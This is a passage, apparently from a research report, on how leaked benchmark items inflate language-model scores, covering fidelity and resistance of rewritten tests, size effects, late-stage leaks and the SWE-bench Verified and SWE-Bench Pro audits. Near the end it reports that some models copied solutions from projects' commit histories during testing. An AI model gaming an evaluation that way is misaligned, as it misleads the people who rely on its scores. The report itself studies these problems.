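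The team chose ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three checks for contamination, then fine-tuned them on five benchmarks. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of a test with 20,000 other examples. For intensive contamination, they trained on the test alone, three times over. They judged each updating method by two measures:

fidelity = 1 − share of questions on which the clean model's result differs between the original and updated versions

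resistance = 1 − share of updated questions on which the clean and contaminated models' results differ

Each result here is either right or wrong. An unchanged test has a fidelity of 1 but may have low resistance. An unrelated replacement would usually have high resistance and low fidelity. The table shows averages over the ten models on MMLU.

| Version of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
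|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| MPA (six kinds of change combined) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New questions that require analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

None of the 16 methods that keep a question's meaning had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. The four methods that write different questions improved resistance on both benchmarks where the team tried them, but their fidelity was low. Heavier changes can also make the original answer wrong, as happened when MPA added "In the United States" to a question about the voting age.

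A test meant to be new can have low fidelity without being faulty. A clean model that scores 60% on each of two unrelated tests would have a fidelity of about 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²), so even good new questions would score low. Resistance also has a weakness, because any change in a model's results lowers it, whether the cause is memory, real learning or chance. On GSM8K, resistance stayed between 0.74 and 0.77 under mild contamination, however the team changed the questions. Falcon3 10B gained only 0.8 points from that contamination, but it got about a tenth of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong.

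Three pairs of related models in Sun and colleagues' study allow a comparison by size, although size is not the study's focus. The table shows how many points each model gained on the unchanged test after mild contamination. These gains include any real learning, because there was no set of unseen items to compare with.

| Leaked test | Llama 3B → 8B | Yi 6B → 34B | Qwen2.5 14B → 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
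| RepliQA | 10.1 → 53.8 | 27.0 → 83.1 | 29.5 → 34.0 |
| MMLU | 5.1 → 14.1 | 7.0 → 15.6 | 2.3 → 5.9 |
| ARC | 5.3 → 9.6 | 8.1 → 5.5 | 0.9 → 0.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 26.0 → 23.8 | 23.4 → 17.4 | 4.2 → 5.1 |
| GSM8K | 12.5 → 8.3 | 15.4 → 6.5 | 12.3 → 15.6 |

The larger model gained more in every pair on RepliQA and MMLU, but there was no consistent pattern on the other tests. RepliQA asks about invented people and places, so a model can hardly answer without having seen the material. Headroom cannot explain the difference between the Yi models on RepliQA. The 34B model gained 92.9 points under intensive contamination, so its clean score was at most about 7%, and the 6B model could not have had much more headroom.

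The published resistance scores are averages over all ten models, so they do not show directly whether an updated test still favours the larger ones. For RepliQA, however, they limit how much any one model could have gained. Translating the test into Chinese raised resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966, so the leak changed an average of only 3.4% of results on the translated test, or a total of 34 percentage points over the ten models. Even if all of that change had been extra correct answers from Yi 34B, its gain would have fallen from 83 points to 34.

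Translation therefore removed at least half of that model's advantage from the leak, and probably far more. Translating the questions into Chinese and back had no effect (0.710). A thorough change of wording can evidently block recall of isolated facts, but it had little effect on MMLU or GSM8K, where the models may have gained something more general from the leaked items.

### Ageing

A new test becomes vulnerable to contamination once its makers publish it. Its items can then enter training data directly, along with near-copies from solutions and imitations. The same is true of refreshed versions of old tests. Cohen-Inger and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues have both put their reworded questions online. Developers also use AI to reword training text on a large scale, so one leaked item can become many equivalent ones.

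Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of ageing in their six benchmarks, which date from 2017 to 2020. If models had memorised more of the older benchmarks, more models should do better on the original wording of those benchmarks than on the paraphrases. The correlation with release date was in that direction (−0.33), but with six benchmarks it could easily be chance. Even the newest benchmark was several years older than most of the models, so the comparison could not show how quickly a test ages in its first months.

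The scale effect can return as new test items age. If a developer trains several sizes of model on the same later crawl, they all train on the leaked items, and the larger ones may again memorise more. Ageing can also favour a smaller model. If a large model came out before a test and a small one came out a year after it, only the small one can have trained on the items, and the published scores will understate the benefit of size.

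## Whether the effect reaches today's largest models

Nobody has published a controlled measurement of the scale effect in frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Experiments that plant leaks in pre-training have only used models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on leaked items takes less compute and has been tested on larger models, but Singh and colleagues point out that it shows the effect of leaks scattered through pre-training text less clearly. Any claim about frontier models is therefore an extrapolation from smaller ones, and frontier training differs in ways that could make inflation smaller or larger.

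### Reasons to expect little inflation

Frontier developers train on so much text that the effect of a few early copies of a test should fade, as it did in heavily overtrained small models. But the largest models may not be overtrained in the same sense. Kimi K2, for example, is heavily overtrained if only its active parameters store test items. If all its parameters do, it is not heavily overtrained, and even a few copies could matter.

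Frontier models also have little to gain from leaked items on easy tests, because they already score high without them. They have much more room to gain on hard tests such as SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, where the best models initially scored 23.3% on the public part.

Developers also filter test items out of their training data, and filters that compare meanings catch many disguised copies. Filtering works less well when the test overlaps with the material a model is supposed to learn, as tests built from public code do.

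### Leaks late in training

Most developers follow pre-training with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text rich in maths, code and worked questions. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come after that. A test item leaked into one of these later stages makes up a larger share of the data than it would in pre-training, and less new text follows it.

Five leaked copies of a 200,000-token test contain a million tokens. That is one part in 15 million of a 15-trillion-token pre-training run, but one part in 100,000 of a 100-billion-token mid-training stage and one part in a thousand of a billion-token fine-tuning set. Leaks are also common in the kind of data used in late stages, as NVIDIA's engineers found with MATH-500 and the Olmo 3 team found with GSM8K.

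Leaked test items do not always have a larger effect when they appear late in training. In the translation experiment, copies spread evenly over training inflated scores more than the same number inserted late. Learning rates are also usually low near the end of pre-training, so each exposure changes the parameters less.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after a leak

An early leak may also matter again after later training on clean data. Kocyigit and Yildirim tested this with the 0.5B and 1.5B versions of Qwen2.5 and the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3. They continued pre-training each model on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and maths, with and without five copies of GSM8K and MBPP in the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores jumped right after the leak, more on MBPP than on GSM8K, then fell almost to those of the clean models.

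The researchers then trained both versions of each model on the benchmarks' practice questions, which contained no test items. The two methods were fine-tuning on worked solutions and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model wrote sixteen answers to each maths question, simple rules scored them for correctness and layout, and training favoured the higher-scoring answers. The table shows the results on maths.

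| Stage | Contaminated model's lead on GSM8K | Its lead on GSMPlus | Inflation as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | Close to zero | Close to zero | Rises |
| After fine-tuning | Above 2 points, except in Qwen 0.5B | No clear change | Rises |
| After reinforcement learning | Above 2 points | Also grows, but less | Falls, even below zero |

Kocyigit and Yildirim conclude that further pre-training hides the leaked information without erasing it, and that later training can bring it back. They also conclude that larger models memorise leaked answers when fine-tuned, but develop more general skill from the leak under reinforcement learning. If that holds for frontier models, which receive a lot of reinforcement learning, their scores could be less inflated than the base models' results suggest.

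The evidence for this is weak because the leads were small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so for a model that scores 60%, the paper's formula gives a margin of error of about 3.7 points on the gap between two versions. Nearly all the leads were between 2 and 4 points, and the largest was for the smallest model, after reinforcement learning. The formula treats the two scores as independent, which probably makes the margin too wide, but it also leaves out variation between training runs.

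After the leak, the larger models also trained on less new text per parameter, about 6 tokens for the 4B model compared with about 46 for the 0.5B model. Relative to their size, they therefore had less training in which to forget the leaked items.

Two other features of the design could explain the contrast between the training methods. The fine-tuning examples had the same layout as the leaked items and the test prompt, while the reinforcement learning used a different layout with marked sections for reasoning and answer. Fine-tuning may therefore have given models practice in the layout that triggers recall of the memorised text. A larger model may also use its memory of GSM8K on the edited problems in GSMPlus, which would make its inflation look smaller. The coding results are some evidence against the second explanation, since reinforcement learning also increased the contaminated models'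 lead on HumanEval, which is not derived from MBPP. But the smallest models' coding scores were too noisy to compare the effect across sizes.

In the MATH experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the leaked solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues note that they leaked the test while training from scratch, whereas Kocyigit and Yildirim leaked it into finished models. The number of copies may also matter, since fine-tuning did harm only above 10 copies and Kocyigit and Yildirim used five. Neither team put test items into the reinforcement learning itself, where a model would earn rewards directly for the leaked answers.

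### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of leaked items in frontier models is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version. It stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests are faulty, and models have seen some of the solutions.

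To test whether three models had memorized the tasks, the researchers had GPT-5 question them over 15 turns, adapting its prompts as it went. GPT-5 had the solutions, and a judge model checked that its prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact code change for a problem in the web framework Django when given a few words of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did much the same for another Django problem when given only the task's number.

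The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model recalled the lines that a fix had removed from the astronomy library Astropy, along with the comment above them. Those lines were in the public code before the fix, and a model taking the test would see them anyway. Recalling them shows familiarity with the code, but not necessarily with the solution.

Developers cannot easily filter out this kind of leak. Any later copy of Django contains the fixes, and its release notes describe some of them. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are markers that developers can use to exclude a file from training. Both protect the packaged test but not the projects it came from. Removing those projects from the training data would also remove code that a programming model is supposed to know.

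### Memorised fixes and faulty tests

OpenAI's engineers audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

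These 82 tasks alone are 16% of the test. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives that estimate but now labels the test "Flawed", one of three labels used in its Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026) announced the launch of this auditing project in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

Overly strict tests lower scores and memorised fixes raise them, so the two problems partly cancel out in the overall score. They are also linked, because a model that has memorised the original fix may include the unstated details that a faulty test checks for. One Django task requires a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning contained the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

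GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all of them from memory, memory added 6.2 points to its score. The true inflation could be lower, since a model can sometimes guess a function name from the style of the surrounding code. It could also be higher, because memory may have helped with sound tasks. OpenAI says that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but it does not publish success rates for seen and unseen tasks or the number of tasks each model could recall.

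### Scores on the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The technology site devtake reported in spring 2026 that frontier models scored around 80% on the old test, while the leader on the new one, GPT-5.4, reached 59.1%. The difference of about 21 points may not all be inflation in the old scores.

But SWE-Bench Pro is also much harder. In a sample of SWE-bench Verified fixes examined by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, the average fix changed about 17 lines. According to devtake, solutions on SWE-Bench Pro average 107 lines across about four files, and many tasks use languages other than Python. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 59.1% means about 1.4 to 1. If the new tasks cut every model's odds of success by a factor of 2.8, an uncontaminated model that scored 80% on the old test would lose the same 21 points.

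GSM1k's makers could check its difficulty by testing people and models older than GSM8K. That check is hard to repeat here, because models old enough not to have seen the fixes can solve almost none of the tasks. Longer fixes are also harder to recite from memory, so the same leak might inflate scores less on the new test. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorization on that test, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

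OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the replacement benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 66%. A higher score does not necessarily mean that a model memorized solutions, because some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete solutions.

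Some models also found answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Such copying raises scores without any leak into training data. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the changes made after each problem was reported and blocks internet access.

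The testing set-up can affect scores too. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its tools, environments and token limits. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware behind its results because infrastructure may affect them. If one laboratory runs the old test and another runs the new one, their scores can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to either test.

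SWE-Bench Pro also has a private part, built from companies' unpublished code, which allows a somewhat better comparison. The software vendor Morph reports that in September 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 61.5% on the public part and 51.5% on the private one, a drop of 10 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.1% on the private part, about 5 points below the 51.9% that devtake gives for the public one. The private part has only 276 tasks, so each drop has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the two drops are not clearly different. Company code may also be harder to work with, which could account for some of each drop. Neither developer has disclosed its model's size, so even a reliable difference between the drops would not show whether larger models gain more from leaked items.

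In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements of its tests, its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would help readers tell faulty tests from memorised solutions. Comparing models by size would also require these scores for several models from one family.

### What blocks a direct answer

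OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their frontier models, and prices or names such as "mini" and "Flash" indicate size only roughly. For mixtures of experts, even when the count is published, it is unclear whether total or active parameters matter. Outsiders also cannot search the training data, so they do not know how many copies of a test it contains or at which stage of training they were used.

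Even models in the same family differ in more than size. A developer may give the smaller model more text per parameter, a different mix of data and less reinforcement learning. Smaller models also often train on a larger model's output, which can pass on answers the larger model has memorised. Of the three models in OpenAI's published examples, Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, needed the least prompting, but OpenAI picked the examples by hand and the models come from different companies.

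Only a frontier model's developers could train an otherwise identical model without the leaked test items, and doing so would roughly double the cost of training. Developers of fully open models such as Olmo 3 publish their training data, but these models are much smaller.

### An experiment that would settle it

A developer with a large computing budget could answer most of the question without using a frontier model. The experiment would need at least four models of the same design but different sizes, all trained on the same data mix with the same number of tokens per parameter. The table shows one version, with 100 tokens per parameter and a leaked test of 200,000 tokens. The computing estimates assume each H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

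| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Copies at a dose of 0.002% | Dose with 10 copies | H100 hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 100 billion | 10 | 0.002% | 400 |
| 4B | 400 billion | 40 | 0.0005% | 7,000 |
| 16B | 1.6 trillion | 160 | 0.0001% | 110,000 |
| 64B | 6.4 trillion | 640 | 0.00003% | 1.7 million |

Neither a fixed dose nor a fixed number of copies is a neutral comparison, so the researchers would need to test both. If inflation still grew with model size when the number of copies was fixed, extra copies in the larger models' training data could not explain the growth. If inflation did not grow with size at a fixed dose, the scale effect would have disappeared even under conditions that favour it.

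Writers would produce about 4,000 new items and keep them private. The researchers would leak a randomly chosen half and use the other half as the matched new test, so the halves could differ in difficulty only by chance. Training on the leaked half could still raise scores on the unseen half, as it did with MuSR, so they would also need a test of the same skill in another format. To control for headroom, they could compare models of different sizes on items that their clean twins solve equally often.

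Each size would need a clean run, a run with an early leak and a run with a late leak. The late-leak run could start from a checkpoint taken 90% of the way through the clean run, so it would need only a tenth of the compute of a full run. Every model would then go through the same clean fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, with the same layout for both. Testing a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, would show whether its score inflation is closer to that of the ordinary 4B model or the 16B one.

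Chance would still affect the results. With 2,000 items in each half, the standard error is up to 2.2 points for one model's inflation and up to 3.2 points for the difference in inflation between two models. Using the same items for every model reduces the error in that difference, but only repeated training runs can show how much the results vary between runs. Repeats are cheap for the small models, but at $2 per chip-hour, one run of the 64B model would cost about $3.4 million, so a developer might repeat only the late leak at that size.

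Comparing early and late leaks would also help distinguish between the explanations. If inflation depends on training volume, early leaks should leave almost none at any model size, while late leaks should still leave some. If larger models retain memorised text for longer, the early leak should inflate the 64B model's score more than the 1B model's, even when both are trained on the same amount of text per parameter.
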